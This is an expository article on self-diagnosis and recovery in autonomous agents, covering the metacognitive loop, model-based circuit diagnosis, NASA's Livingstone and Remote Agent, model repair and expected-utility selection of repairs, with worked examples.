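# Self-diagnosis and recovery in autonomous agents and learned controllers

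## Why autonomous agents break, and what a repair layer is

Self-diagnosis and recovery is the ability of an autonomous agent to detect that something has gone wrong in its own operation, work out a likely cause, and change its behaviour until it performs acceptably again. An autonomous agent is any system that pursues a goal with little or no human intervention, such as a spacecraft, a driverless car, a robot arm, or a language model that writes and runs code. Engineers have long built such abilities into machines, often calling them fault detection, isolation and recovery. They usually wrote the checks, lists of faults and remedies by hand for each machine. Many newer agents run on neural networks trained from data. Nobody specified how these networks work inside, so it is hard to list the ways they will fail. It is an open question how many of the older methods still work on these agents.

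### A fence and a satellite

Papers on the metacognitive loop, a general scheme for self-repair that researchers in Maryland developed in the 2000s, repeatedly cite two accidents. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) describes both. One involved a vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organised by the US Department of Defense's research agency. The vehicle ran into a fence that its sensors did not detect. Because the control program had no record of an obstacle, it kept commanding the vehicle to move forward. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) adds that someone eventually had to shut the vehicle down before it burned out its motors.

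The other accident involved a satellite. Mission control ordered it to turn and examine a distant star, which pointed its antenna away from Earth. The command sequence didn't include an instruction to turn back, and the satellite could no longer receive new ones. Mission control waited months for the orbit to bring the satellite into a position where it could receive commands again, and Anderson and colleagues count it as lost. The papers don't name the vehicle or the satellite, or cite a record of either accident, so the stories are more useful as illustrations than as accident reports.

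No part had broken in either case. The vehicle's program ran as written for a clear road, and the satellite carried out its orders exactly. Each lacked a check on its own operation. *The Metacognitive Loop* (Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues) describes the two checks, which are whether the vehicle is moving forward when it should be and whether the satellite is receiving instructions when it should be. The vehicle can run its check without knowing about fences, by comparing the motion its program commands with the change in position its instruments measure. If the wheels turn for a minute and the position stays the same, something is wrong. For the satellite, a timer that restarts with every message from Earth would be enough, as long as its limit exceeds the longest planned silence.

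Detecting the problem would not have been enough for either machine to recover. The vehicle would still have had to back off and find another way, and Haidarian and colleagues claim only that small random movements would have been better than staying stuck. For the satellite, turning back to the last orientation in which messages arrived seems better than moving randomly. But neither machine could try anything while it had no way of detecting that its situation had changed.

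### Brittleness and the limits of foresight

Anderson and Perlis call this kind of failure *brittleness*, meaning that a system built for specific tasks fails completely when an unanticipated change takes it even slightly outside its specifications. They consider it arguably the most important problem in AI. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, by Schmill, Oates and colleagues, describes how all fifteen vehicles in the 2004 Grand Challenge met situations they were unprepared for. Each team had qualified by getting a vehicle around a mile-long obstacle course, but the race course was longer. Some vehicles broke down mechanically, while others left the route and ran into obstacles that their programs could not handle. Several got stuck on an embankment.

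Schmill and colleagues call the method that failed these teams *defensive design*. The engineer tries to list in advance the ways a system might fail and prepares a response to each, but the list can never be complete for a machine that works outdoors.

One expectation covers many causes of failure, though a designer still has to think of it, and "forward progress" is easy to think of after the accident. A check on progress would go off at a fence, in deep mud, on an embankment or with a seized brake, and also for causes that no engineer had imagined. Anderson and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance which parts of a vast and changeable world will matter, but the system is small, its designers know how to measure its performance, and any change in the world that matters will affect that performance.

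That holds only up to a point. Anderson and colleagues concede that if a change creates a better option without hurting current results, for example in a region the agent has reason to avoid, the agent will not discover it. Harm can also occur before performance drops, as when a vehicle makes good forward progress toward a cliff edge.

### The basic terms

A *perturbation* is any change, in the world or in the agent itself, that affects the agent's performance. Anderson and colleagues count any measurable aspect of the agent's operation as performance, and their examples of internal perturbations include sensors that drift out of calibration, worn parts, and a partly deleted knowledge base. An *expectation* is a statement or prediction of what should happen while the agent works properly. It may concern one action ("this command will move the vehicle forward") or the agent's operation in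 general ("messages from Earth arrive often"). An *anomaly* is a departure from an expectation.

Perturbations and anomalies often occur without each other. A fault that no expectation covers produces no anomaly, as happened with the fence. A noisy sensor can produce an anomaly when nothing important has changed, which is a *false alarm* if the run would have succeeded without intervention.

A *diagnosis* is a hypothesis about the cause of an anomaly. Forming one usually takes some work, because the same anomaly can have several causes. A vehicle whose reported position does not change may be pressing against a fence, spinning its wheels in sand, or moving normally with a dead position sensor. A *repair* is the action or internal change the agent chooses in response. Anderson and Perlis use the word broadly, to cover anything from recalibrating a sensor to training a new behaviour or changing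 the rules by which the agent reasons. *Recovery* is the return to acceptable performance.

Repair does not always require a diagnosis. Anderson and Perlis point out that an agent can do better just by noticing that something is wrong, and then asking for help, trying things at random, or giving up and working on something else. Anderson and colleagues add a more modest option, in which the agent puts itself into a safe state, where it cannot harm itself or anything else, and calls for help. How much a correct diagnosis adds to these measures depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong repair are.

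### Two levels

The check on forward progress must not rely on the driving program's map of obstacles, because the fence was missing from that map. Designers therefore tend to separate two levels. The *object level* does the task; it may be a planner, a neural network or a language-model agent, and Haidarian and colleagues call it the *host*. The *meta-level* monitors the object level and intervenes when it goes wrong. A *repair layer* is a meta-level designed to get the object level working again.

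The arrangement comes from psychology. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) took the names of the two levels from David Hilbert's metamathematics and Rudolf Carnap's metalanguage, and applied them to the way people manage their own memory. *Monitoring* carries information about the object level's state up to the meta-level. Information flows down in *control*, through which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an action at the object level, or changes the process itself. Nelson and Narens compare the pair to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. Speaking brings in no information, so control needs a separate monitoring channel.

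The meta-level contains a model of the object level, which monitoring keeps up to date, but the object level has no model of the meta-level. Nelson and Narens take the requirement for a model from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), who argued that a system needs a model of a changing process to steer it towards a goal. They also note that a mechanism with control but no monitoring gets no feedback. If it can only monitor, it can watch events but not affect them, like a spy or a time traveller who may not change history.

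Nelson and Narens's standard example is a student preparing for an exam. She judges how well she has learned an item, which is monitoring, and decides whether to keep studying it, which is control. They recount an experiment in which students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on the test. The students then recalled 49 per cent of the items. Their rule for when to stop was sound, but they badly misjudged how well they had learned the items. Similarly, a repair layer with an excellent set of repairs will still do the wrong thing if its monitoring of the host is wrong.

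Computer scientists adopted the scheme with few changes. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, describe reasoning about reasoning as introspective monitoring followed by meta-level control. Schmill and colleagues added a third level underneath, the *ground level* of sensors and motors, through which the object level interacts with the world. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, applied the two levels to language-model agents, programs in which a language model works in a loop with tools, memory and a plan. They argue that current frameworks for such agents usually lack an explicit meta-level. Loops in which a model criticises its answer and tries again come closest, but these mostly revise one local answer and don't supervise the whole run. Upreti and colleagues also cite evidence that models can carry usable signals about their own reliability and still fail to act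 on them.

### Why learned controllers are harder to repair

A *learned controller*, or *policy*, is a mapping from observations to actions that is learned from data or reward rather than programmed step by step. A common kind in robotics is the *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into arm movements and is usually built on a pretrained vision-language model. A policy is *frozen* if its parameters stay fixed after training. The people who run a robot often have to leave its policy frozen because they lack the data or computing power to retrain it.

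Such a controller provides very little information for diagnosing a failure. A classical planner stores explicit statements about its actions, for instance that opening the gripper releases the cup. If the gripper opens and the cup stays put, the outcome contradicts that statement, and the fault is probably in the statement, the gripper or the sensor that reports on the cup. In a neural policy, no parameter stands for the cup or for letting go. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes AI components as opaque for this reason, since their behaviour emerges from millions of interacting parameters rather than from explicit rules. A basic policy also outputs only a movement, without predicting its result, so the expectation to compare with the outcome has to come from elsewhere.

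The training data make the problem worse. Developers often train robot policies by imitation, using recordings of people doing the task, and they mostly keep the recordings in which the task went well. The data therefore include many examples of cups being moved to a shelf and few of cups rolling under the table. Training by trial and error, with a reward for success, exposes a policy to failures, but only those that occur in the training environment. Schmill and colleagues make the general point that learning makes systems more robust only in the situations it was designed for.

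A policy's own mistakes then carry it towards the gaps in its data. A small error puts the arm slightly off the path that the demonstrations followed. The policy has seen fewer examples from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, which takes the arm further off. Suppose a task takes T steps and a policy in familiar states errs with probability ε at each step. If it gets back on course after every error, the expected number of wrong steps is εT. If an error instead leaves it lost for the rest of the run, the probability that it is lost by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summing this over all T steps gives the expected number of wrong steps, which is roughly εT²/2 when εT is small. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the first policy makes one wrong step on average and the second about 37. Real policies fall somewhere between, as many small errors do no harm. But the difference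 between 1 and 37 comes entirely from the ability to get back on course, which is what a policy learns least from successful demonstrations.

A repair layer for a frozen policy therefore has to work from the outside. It can observe the network's inputs and outputs and, if the developers grant access, its internal activations. Failure detectors trained on recorded runs use these signals. The layer's interventions are also coarse. It can stop the robot, move it back to an earlier position, reword the instruction or hand over to another controller, but it cannot correct the specific false belief that caused the failure, because nobody can identify such a belief in the network.

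### What a designer may supply

*Hand-written diagnostics* covers four things that a designer may supply for a particular system: the expectations, the possible causes, the available repairs, and the rule for choosing a repair. A designer's notes for the vehicle and the satellite might have looked like this (the entries are invented).

| | Vehicle at the fence | Satellite facing away from Earth |
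|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Position changes within ten seconds of a command to drive | A message from Earth arrives at least once a day |
| Possible causes | Undetected obstacle; slipping wheels; dead position sensor | Antenna points the wrong way; receiver has failed; ground station is down |
| Available repairs | Reverse and steer round; test the sensor; stop and call the team | Return to the last orientation with contact; switch to a spare receiver; wait |
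| Selection rule | Cheapest repair first; stop after three failures | Return first, since it costs only observing time |

A system may not need all of these entries, and some can come from sources other than its designer. An agent that stops at every anomaly needs no list of causes and hardly any rule for choosing a response. An agent can also learn expectations by recording what normally follows its actions, and find unlisted repairs by trial and error. General-purpose modules take over part of the designer's work too, although less than their descriptions may suggest. The module by Haidarian and colleagues comes with general types of failure and weighs each response by its cost and probability of success. They call connecting it to a new host basically "plug-and-play", but the host's designer still has to provide the initial expectations and the list of corrections the host can carry out.

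When the host is a learned policy, the row of causes is probably the hardest to fill by hand, because the policy has no named parts to list. Expectations about the whole task, such as a cup standing on the shelf within a minute, are still easy to write, but they tend to detect failures late, when the cup is already on the floor. For each system that follows, we therefore need to check which of the same four entries a person wrote, which came from data or the agent's own trials, and which the system lacks.

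## Diagnosis from a hand-built model of the system

In the table for the vehicle and the satellite, a designer had to think of every possible cause. A program can instead derive the causes from a description of how each part of a machine behaves when it works. This approach is called *model-based diagnosis*, and two 1987 papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave it its standard form. One of them, Reiter (1987), *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts it with programs such as the medical program MYCIN, which store experts' rules of thumb and so need someone who has seen many failures. Diagnosis from first principles needs only the design of the device and an observation that conflicts with that design.

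### Conflicts and diagnoses

Reiter describes a system by a set of components and a set of logical sentences, called the *system description*. The sentences use a predicate, AB, for "abnormal". A typical sentence is that if x is an adder and is not abnormal, then its output is the sum of its inputs. This does not specify what a broken adder does, so the designer has to describe only correct behaviour and does not need to list the ways an adder can break.

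A fault is present when the system description and the observation contradict the assumption that every component works. The program removes the contradiction by dropping that assumption for some of the components. A *diagnosis* in Reiter's sense is a minimal set of components whose removal from the assumption restores consistency, so the contradiction returns if any one of them is again assumed to work. Without the minimality condition, the set of all components would always count as a diagnosis.

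Checking every subset takes too long, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Reiter's shortcut, which builds on earlier work by Johan de Kleer, uses *conflict sets*, which are groups of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. At least one component in every conflict set must be faulty, so a diagnosis must include at least one from each. A set that meets this condition is called a *hitting set*, and Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

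The method requires a test for contradictions. No such test works for every description in first-order logic, the language Reiter starts with, but tests exist for digital circuits and many other practical systems.

### Three multipliers and two adders

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, apply the same idea to a small circuit that became the standard example. It has five inputs: A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. Three multipliers feed two adders.

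| Component | Rule when it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

A technician measures outputs of F = 10 and G = 12. The measured F differs from its expected value, which depends on M1, M2 and A1, so these three cannot all be working and {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict.

The correct reading at G reveals another conflict. Suppose M1 and A1 work. Then X is 6, and because F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 and A2 work as well, Z is 6 and G should be 10. But G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict. M2 isn't in it because Y was calculated backwards from F.

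A1 and M1 are both in both conflicts, so either one alone is a diagnosis. M2 is only in {M1, M2, A1}, so it must be paired with a component from the other conflict, which gives {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. With {M2, M3}, M2 would produce 4 instead of 6 and M3 would produce 8, and the two errors would cancel at G.

These four diagnoses can be ranked by assuming that each component fails independently with probability 0.01. The probability that only A1 is faulty is then 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. The probability that only M2 and M3 are faulty is 0.01² × 0.99³, which is 99 times smaller. Of the 32 possible combinations of working and faulty components, 27 are compatible with both readings, since adding faults to a diagnosis never creates a contradiction. Scaling these 27 probabilities to sum to one gives about 0.5 per cent each for {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}, and 47.8 per cent each for {A1} and {M1},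 the figure de Kleer and Williams report. The calculation ignores how likely each fault was to produce exactly these readings, but in their experience this simplification rarely affects the number of measurements.

Another measurement, at X, can distinguish a faulty A1 from a faulty M1. X must be 4 if only M1 is faulty and 6 if only A1 is faulty. Any other value would mean that M1 and at least one other component are faulty. Their program, the General Diagnostic Engine, finds such measuring points automatically. It uses the entropy of the diagnoses' probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when many diagnoses are about equally likely and low when one dominates. For each point, it calculates the expected entropy after a measurement there and converts it to a score between 0 (ideal) and 1 (no information). The scores are 0.28 for X, 0.94 for Y and 0.97 for Z.

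In de Kleer and Williams's worked example, M2 produces a result that is 2 too low and A2 one that is 2 too high. Measuring X gives 6, which raises the probability that A1 is faulty to 94.2 per cent, although A1 is working. Measuring Y then gives 4, which proves that M2 is faulty, and after Z reads 6 the pair {M2, A2} has a probability of 97 per cent. De Kleer and Williams suggest that a technician might stop measuring when one diagnosis reaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would be expensive. Someone who used 0.9 here would have stopped after measuring X and replaced a working adder, because the calculation correctly gave double faults a low probability and this happened to be one.

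The program also assumes that measuring does not disturb the circuit and that faults do not come and go, as they do with a loose contact. It can diagnose faults only in components that the model includes. If solder accidentally connects two wires and the model's only components are multipliers and adders, the program will report a faulty multiplier or adder.

### From diagnosis to recovery

In the circuit example, diagnosis identifies a faulty part, which a person then has to replace. A spacecraft has to manage without someone to make the repair. Engineers divide this larger job into *fault detection, isolation and recovery*. Detection compares measurements with limits or predictions. Isolation is a form of diagnosis that traces the anomaly to a unit the machine can switch off, reset or bypass. Recovery switches to a spare, changes how the machine operates, or puts it into a safe state until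 help arrives.

IBM promoted a similar cycle for computer systems under the name *autonomic computing*, an initiative it began in 2001 because large installations were becoming too complex to manage by hand. A manager program monitors a resource such as a server, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, then repeats the cycle. One of the aims was *self-healing*, the automatic discovery and correction of faults. The cycle sets the order of these steps but doesn't specify how a program should analyse a fault or plan a response. If the designer writes a separate response for every fault, the cycle has the same weakness as defensive design.

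*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) uses one model for both analysis and planning. Williams and Nayak wrote their program, Livingstone, for NASA, which wanted to build new probes quickly and could not program a response to everything that might go wrong over years in space.

A spacecraft changes its state with every command, so Livingstone's model gives each component several *modes*. A valve driver, the electronics that operate a valve, can be on, off, resettable or failed. It passes "open" and "close" commands to the valve when it is on, and passes nothing when it is off. A reset brings a resettable driver back on, but a failed driver stays failed. At each step a component makes either its normal transition or a failure transition, and each transition has a probability. The model describes physical quantities with a few coarse values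 instead of exact numbers, so small modelling errors are less likely to cause false diagnoses.

Livingstone then works through a cycle:

1. It takes the most likely current modes and the commands that the spacecraft has just received, and predicts the sensor readings for the case in which every component makes its normal transition.
2. It compares this prediction with the actual readings. If they agree, it keeps the prediction as its estimate of the new state.
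3. If they disagree, it extracts a conflict, as in the circuit, and moves on to the most probable combination of transitions that avoids it. It continues until it has found the leading explanations. Williams and Nayak call steps 1 to 3 *mode identification*.
4. In *mode reconfiguration*, it searches for the cheapest set of commands that, according to the model, will put the spacecraft into a state that satisfies the current goal.
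5. It passes these commands on for execution and observes the result.

Williams and Nayak illustrate this with the main engine system of the Saturn probe Cassini, which had two engines. Fuel could reach them through latch valves, which open and close repeatedly, and pyro valves, which can change state only once. Suppose the left engine overheats and stops providing thrust. Several combinations of valves would bring fuel to the right engine. The one with the lowest penalty fires the two pyro valves on that side and opens the remaining latch valves. Firing more pyro valves would also work, but would use up parts that the spacecraft might need later. Nobody has to write a rule for an overheated left engine, because the response follows from the layout of the pipes and the penalty assigned to each command.

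Livingstone was tested on a simulated spacecraft based on Cassini, with 80 components and an average of 3.5 modes per component. Even three modes per component would give 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸. In seven failure scenarios, mode identification checked at most 16 combinations and reconfiguration at most 20. Neither took much longer than six seconds on a workstation of the time. The searches were this short because each conflict ruled out a huge number of combinations at once. Two or three explanations usually remained, since spacecraft carry few sensors to save weight.

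Livingstone gets much of its speed by looking only one step ahead. It will not find a repair that needs several commands in a fixed order with waits between them, so another program has to supply such repairs.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space One

NASA launched Deep Space One in October 1998 to test new technology in flight. At times between 17 and 21 May 1999, an AI system called Remote Agent controlled the probe. It combined Livingstone with a planner, which turned goals into a schedule of tasks, and an executive, which broke the tasks down into commands and sent them. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999), operators normally wrote detailed, timed command sequences for each activity. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as thrusting with the ion engine for up to 12 hours.

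When a fault occurred, the executive could try another way of doing the task or ask Livingstone for a recovery. If neither worked, it would abandon the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe state and request a new plan.

The team tested these abilities with simulated failures that looked real to Remote Agent. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* lists four. On 17 May the camera appeared to be stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would keep using. On 21 May an electronics unit appeared to fail, and Remote Agent reactivated it. Next, a sensor appeared to fail, and Remote Agent correctly identified the sensor as faulty rather than the device it was measuring. Finally, a thruster appeared to be stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to another set of thrusters to compensate, SpaceDaily reported.

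The sensor case is the best demonstration of diagnosis because the obvious reading of the data was wrong. But the team knew about these failures in advance and could build its models and ground tests around them. The experiment shows that model-based diagnosis worked on a real spacecraft with a 20 MHz processor. It gives little evidence of how the method would handle unforeseen failures.

In one such failure, on 18 May, the team noticed at 7 a.m. Pacific time that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to shut down when it should have. The component that issued commands had stopped while other parts kept running, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). The cause was a deadlock, a state in which parallel parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. Two years earlier, researchers had found an error of the same form in the agent's software with a tool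 that searches the possible orders of events in a program.

Livingstone's models covered devices such as switches, valves and thrusters, but not the timing of the executive's own code, so Livingstone could not diagnose the failure. Even a correct diagnosis would not have been enough, because Livingstone relied on the executive to carry out its repairs. People on the ground had to notice the missing command and end the run. A separate timer, similar to the one for the lost satellite, might have caught the problem earlier by checking whether the executive was still active.

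According to Nayak and colleagues, Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of the objectives by then. The team put together a new six-hour scenario with three simulated failures and ran it on the spacecraft a little over two days later. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that with this run the experiment met all of its objectives, despite "a couple of bugs".

### Repairing the model

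The discussion so far has assumed that the model is right and a part is faulty. De Kleer and Williams point out that a mismatch between the two can also mean the model is wrong. An engineer troubleshooting a circuit trusts the model and looks for a broken part, whereas a scientist testing a theory trusts the observations and changes the model. An agent also needs to change its model if the world changes and its own parts are fine.

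Research on *open-world novelty* studies this case. Experimenters change the rules of a game or simulation without telling the agent and measure how well it adapts. Stern and colleagues built one such agent, HYDRA, for *Angry Birds*, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot at structures. *NovelGym* (2024), which presents a test environment for such agents, describes HYDRA as a model-based framework with a domain-independent planner, meaning that the planner works from a separate description of the game's rules. If the description is out of date, correcting it is enough to get new plans without rewriting or retraining the planner.

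To correct its model, an agent needs a measure of how badly the model fits and a way to search for a better one. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent fires a bird horizontally from a high ledge. Its model sets the bird's launch speed at 10 metres per second and gravity at 10 metres per second squared. After one second, the bird has fallen 6 metres and moved 10 metres forward. After two seconds, it has fallen 24 metres and moved 20 metres forward. The agent measures inconsistency by adding up the distances between the predicted and observed positions at these two times. At each step of its search, it may change either speed or gravity by 1.

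| Model | Predicted position after 1 s | Predicted position after 2 s | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 m forward, 5 m down | 20 m forward, 20 m down | 5.0 |
| Speed 11 | 11 m forward, 5 m down | 22 m forward, 20 m down | 5.9 |
| Speed 9 | 9 m forward, 5 m down | 18 m forward, 20 m down | 5.9 |
| Gravity 9 | 10 m forward, 4.5 m down | 20 m forward, 18 m down | 7.5 |
| Gravity 11 | 10 m forward, 5.5 m down | 20 m forward, 22 m down | 2.5 |
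| Gravity 12 | 10 m forward, 6 m down | 20 m forward, 24 m down | 0 |

The agent tries the four single edits, continues from the best one (gravity 11), and reaches a perfect fit with gravity 12. Real observations contain noise, so in practice the agent would stop once the inconsistency fell below a threshold. It would also prefer fewer edits, for the same reason Reiter prefers minimal diagnoses.

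As with the circuit, the diagnosis can be ambiguous. If the agent saw only where the bird landed, either higher gravity or a weaker slingshot could explain a short flight. The agent would have to time the fall, or fire from a different height and angle, to tell which.

The search can also reach only the models that the list of edits allows, and someone had to decide that gravity and speed may change. If a wind picks up and the model has no wind, the agent will either find no good fit or settle on a wrong value for gravity that happens to match the last few shots. Other systems try to learn more of the model. *NovelGym* mentions WorldCloner, by Klenk and colleagues, which learns a symbolic description of the normal world and detects novelties by comparing against it. SPOTTER, by Sarathy and colleagues, learns new operators (the planner's descriptions of actions) when a novelty makes a task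 unsolvable with the old ones.

If the agent only needs to continue its current task, it can use an edit that takes much less work. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which covers planners that break tasks into subtasks, includes a definition of repair by Höller and colleagues. After an anomaly, the program rewrites the planning domain so that the last action leads to the state the agent observed, then plans onwards from there. This lets the agent continue, but it does not explain why the action went wrong, so the agent has no reason to expect the same problem next time.

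### What a designer still has to write

The table's four entries for the vehicle and the satellite look different in these systems because much of their content is derived from the model.

| | Circuit diagnosis | Livingstone | Model repair, as in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Calculated from the component rules | Calculated from modes and commands | Calculated from the rules of motion |
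| Possible causes | Any set of listed components | Failure modes written by hand | Edits from a hand-written list |
| Available repairs | None | Commands included in the model | The edit, followed by a new plan |
| Selection rule | Most probable fault | Cheapest commands that reach the goal | Lowest inconsistency, few edits |

This takes less work than defensive design, because a designer describes each component once and the program works out the consequences for combinations of faults that nobody considered. Bernard and colleagues expected future missions to reuse Remote Agent's reasoning programs unchanged. But every mission would need new models, and whoever writes them has to know the parts, their connections and their correct behaviour. The developers of the metacognitive loop object that nobody can model everything that might matter in a changing world.

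A neural policy creates a more basic difficulty. Suppose a policy drops a cup, and we apply Reiter's definition with the network's units as the components and their arithmetic as the system description. Every unit has computed its output as its parameters specify, so the observation is consistent with every component working correctly. Reiter's theory therefore gives the empty set as the only diagnosis, meaning that no component is faulty.

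Adding the requirement that the cup must end up on the shelf does produce a contradiction, but this requirement applies to the whole movement. In a typical network, nearly every unit contributes to the movement. If a million units form a single conflict, the minimal hitting sets are the million individual units, and there is no reason to prefer one over another.

Measuring X helped diagnose the circuit because the rule for M1 gave 6 as the correct value. An engineer with access to a network can read every activation in it, but has no independent source for what each one should be, so further measurements do not help in the same way. Some robots learn a model of their own body from data. This model can supply the correct values for a joint or a leg, but not for the inside of the policy that moves it.

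A designer can still treat the whole policy as one component, alongside the camera, the arm and the gripper. If the policy commands the gripper to close and the gripper stays open, the model points to the gripper. If the camera, arm and gripper all pass their checks and the cup is on the floor, the policy is the only component left that could be at fault. That justifies trying again or handing over to another controller, but it doesn't show what to change in the policy.

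## The metacognitive loop: a general module that selects repairs

The metacognitive loop relies on responses like trying again or handing over to another controller, which don't require knowing what went wrong inside a policy. Its developers, including Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and Tim Oates, proposed that a short list of general responses covers almost every anomaly, so a designer does not have to foresee each one. They set out to build a single repair layer that could choose from such a list for a planner, a robot or a dialogue program.

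### The hypothesis

Haidarian and colleagues give nine examples of general responses: try again, ignore the anomaly, ask for help, confirm the data, check the equipment, make small random changes, start training, give up, and shut down. They think people rely on these constantly. Someone whose key will not turn in a lock may try again, check that it is the right key, jiggle it, and finally call a locksmith, without knowing how a lock works. Haidarian and colleagues argue that people also learn special methods for particular problems, by dealing with anomalies for which they had no method.

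The argument for a short list is that many different perturbations cause the same few kinds of failure, and even fewer responses are needed to deal with those failures. A rock, a fence and a fallen branch can each block a rover, for example, and backing off is a reasonable response to all of them. Schmill and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis they had yet to test. They also distinguished two kinds of generality, and a module can have either without the other. A module is general across systems if it connects easily to many kinds of host, and general across anomalies if its categories cover almost anything that can go wrong in a host.

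Taken literally, the claim about coverage is almost trivially true, because asking for help and giving up are possible responses to any anomaly. It is harder to show that a general module chooses responses well enough to outperform a timer that stops the machine and calls its operators. Whether it does depends on how the module gets from an anomaly to a response.

### Note, assess and guide

The loop *notes* an anomaly, *assesses* its likely cause and seriousness, and *guides* a response into place. Each of these three phases has its own hierarchy of concepts, which the developers call an *ontology*. The first contains *indications*, which are general types of sign that something is wrong. The second contains *failures*, which are the underlying causes, and the third contains *responses*.

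In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues trace an anomaly through all three. Their example is a program that plays Bolo, a video game in which players command tanks. One of the program's expectations is that its tank will survive.

1. **Note.** An enemy destroys the tank, which violates the expectation. The module describes the violation in general terms: it concerns a state variable, the variable can only be true or false, and it changed when it should have stayed the same. Together these activate an indication called "unanticipated state change".
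2. **Assess.** This indication has links to several failures. The sensor that reports the loss of a tank may be faulty, though that is unlikely. Otherwise the program has a wrong model of its actions, a wrong plan, or both.
3. **Guide.** The suspected failures have links to general responses, such as amending the plan. Below these are the concrete actions that this host can carry out, such as running its planner again. The module ranks the concrete actions and recommends the best one to the host.
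4. **Check.** If no further violation follows, the module makes the change permanent. If the problem persists, the module records that the response failed, recalculates its ranking and recommends another.

The reasoning therefore moves from details of the host to general concepts and back. The failures in the middle are the most general part, and none is specific to tanks.

The ontologies form a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables whose links carry conditional probabilities, so that evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others. Cox and Perlis, in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, describe a version in which every variable is true or false. An indication is true if the module has observed it. A failure is true if it has occurred. The module cannot observe this directly, so it calculates a probability from the indications. A response is true if it will probably repair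 the failure. Each response also has a cost, and the module chooses the one with the highest expected utility. In an earlier version without probabilities, active concepts passed activation to linked concepts, and a failed response sent an inhibiting signal back along the same path.

### Why the module needs a layer of failures

The first versions of the loop went directly from an anomaly to a response. Schmill and colleagues added the failures between the two because one indication can have several causes, and some causes become plausible only when several indications occur together.

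In an invented example of what the extra layer does, a rover has stalled, and the module estimates a probability of 0.6 that something is blocking it and 0.4 that it has a wheel fault. Backing off fixes a block with probability 0.8 and a wheel fault with probability 0.1, while asking for help fixes either problem with probability 0.95. A fix is worth 10 points, backing off subtracts 1 point, and asking for help subtracts 6.

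Backing off works with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. Its expected utility is the value of a cure times this probability, minus the cost, or 10 × 0.52 − 1 = 4.2. Asking for help has an expected utility of 10 × 0.95 − 6 = 3.5, so the rover backs off.

Suppose the rover backs off but remains stuck. Backing off fails with probability 0.2 if something is blocking the rover and 0.9 if a wheel is faulty. The probability of a block and a failed attempt was 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and that of a wheel fault and a failed attempt was 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives new probabilities of 0.25 for a block and 0.75 for a wheel fault. If a second attempt is independent of the first, it works with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275 and scores 1.75. Asking for help still scores 3.5, so the rover now asks for help. Assuming independence overstates the second attempt's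 chance of success, since a rover wedged between two rocks will probably fail again for the same reason.

A failed response also changes the ratings of responses the rover has not tried. Suppose the rover can reset its wheel motors at a cost of 3, and the reset cures a wheel fault with probability 0.9 but never cures a block.

| Response | Score at first | Score after backing off has failed |
|---|---|---|
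| Back off | 4.2 | 1.75 |
| Ask for help | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reset the motors | 0.6 | 3.75 |

Resetting the motors moves from last choice to first because the failed attempt to back off made a wheel fault more likely. If the module had only a direct link from "stalled" to each response, the failure would count against backing off but give no reason to prefer a reset.

The choice also depends on the scoring rule. Schmill and colleagues multiplied the cost of a response by the probability that it would fail, and presumably the response with the lowest score went first. In the rover example, backing off would score 1 × 0.48 = 0.48 and asking for help 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, so the rover would ask for help immediately. This rule counts a response's cost only if the response fails, so a response that is certain to work scores zero however high its cost. Expected utility corrects this by counting the cost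 whether or not the response works.

Rating one response at a time still overlooks plans that combine responses. After the first failure, if a reset isn't available, the rover could back off once more and ask for help only if that failed too. This plan is worth 1.75 + 0.725 × 3.5, or about 4.3, compared with 3.5 for asking immediately. The calculation assumes that a short delay does no harm and that help will still be available with the same penalty.

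The module must also determine when a response has failed. Backing off takes seconds, but retraining may take hours, during which the anomaly may continue. Other repairs work only some of the time or need feedback from the host. Schmill and colleagues called this decision complex and left it to further research.

### Sending the wrong train

The developers mainly applied the metacognitive loop to dialogue between people and computers. They first added it to TRAINS-96, an existing program that let users control simulated trains in ordinary English. A user might type "Send the Boston train to New York" when several trains were in Boston. If the program moved the wrong one, the user might reply, "No, send the Boston train to New York." The original program then sent the same train again. With the loop, the program detected that the user had rejected its action and repeated the command, identified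 its choice of train as a possible error, and sent a different one. If there was no other train in Boston, it asked the user to name the train.

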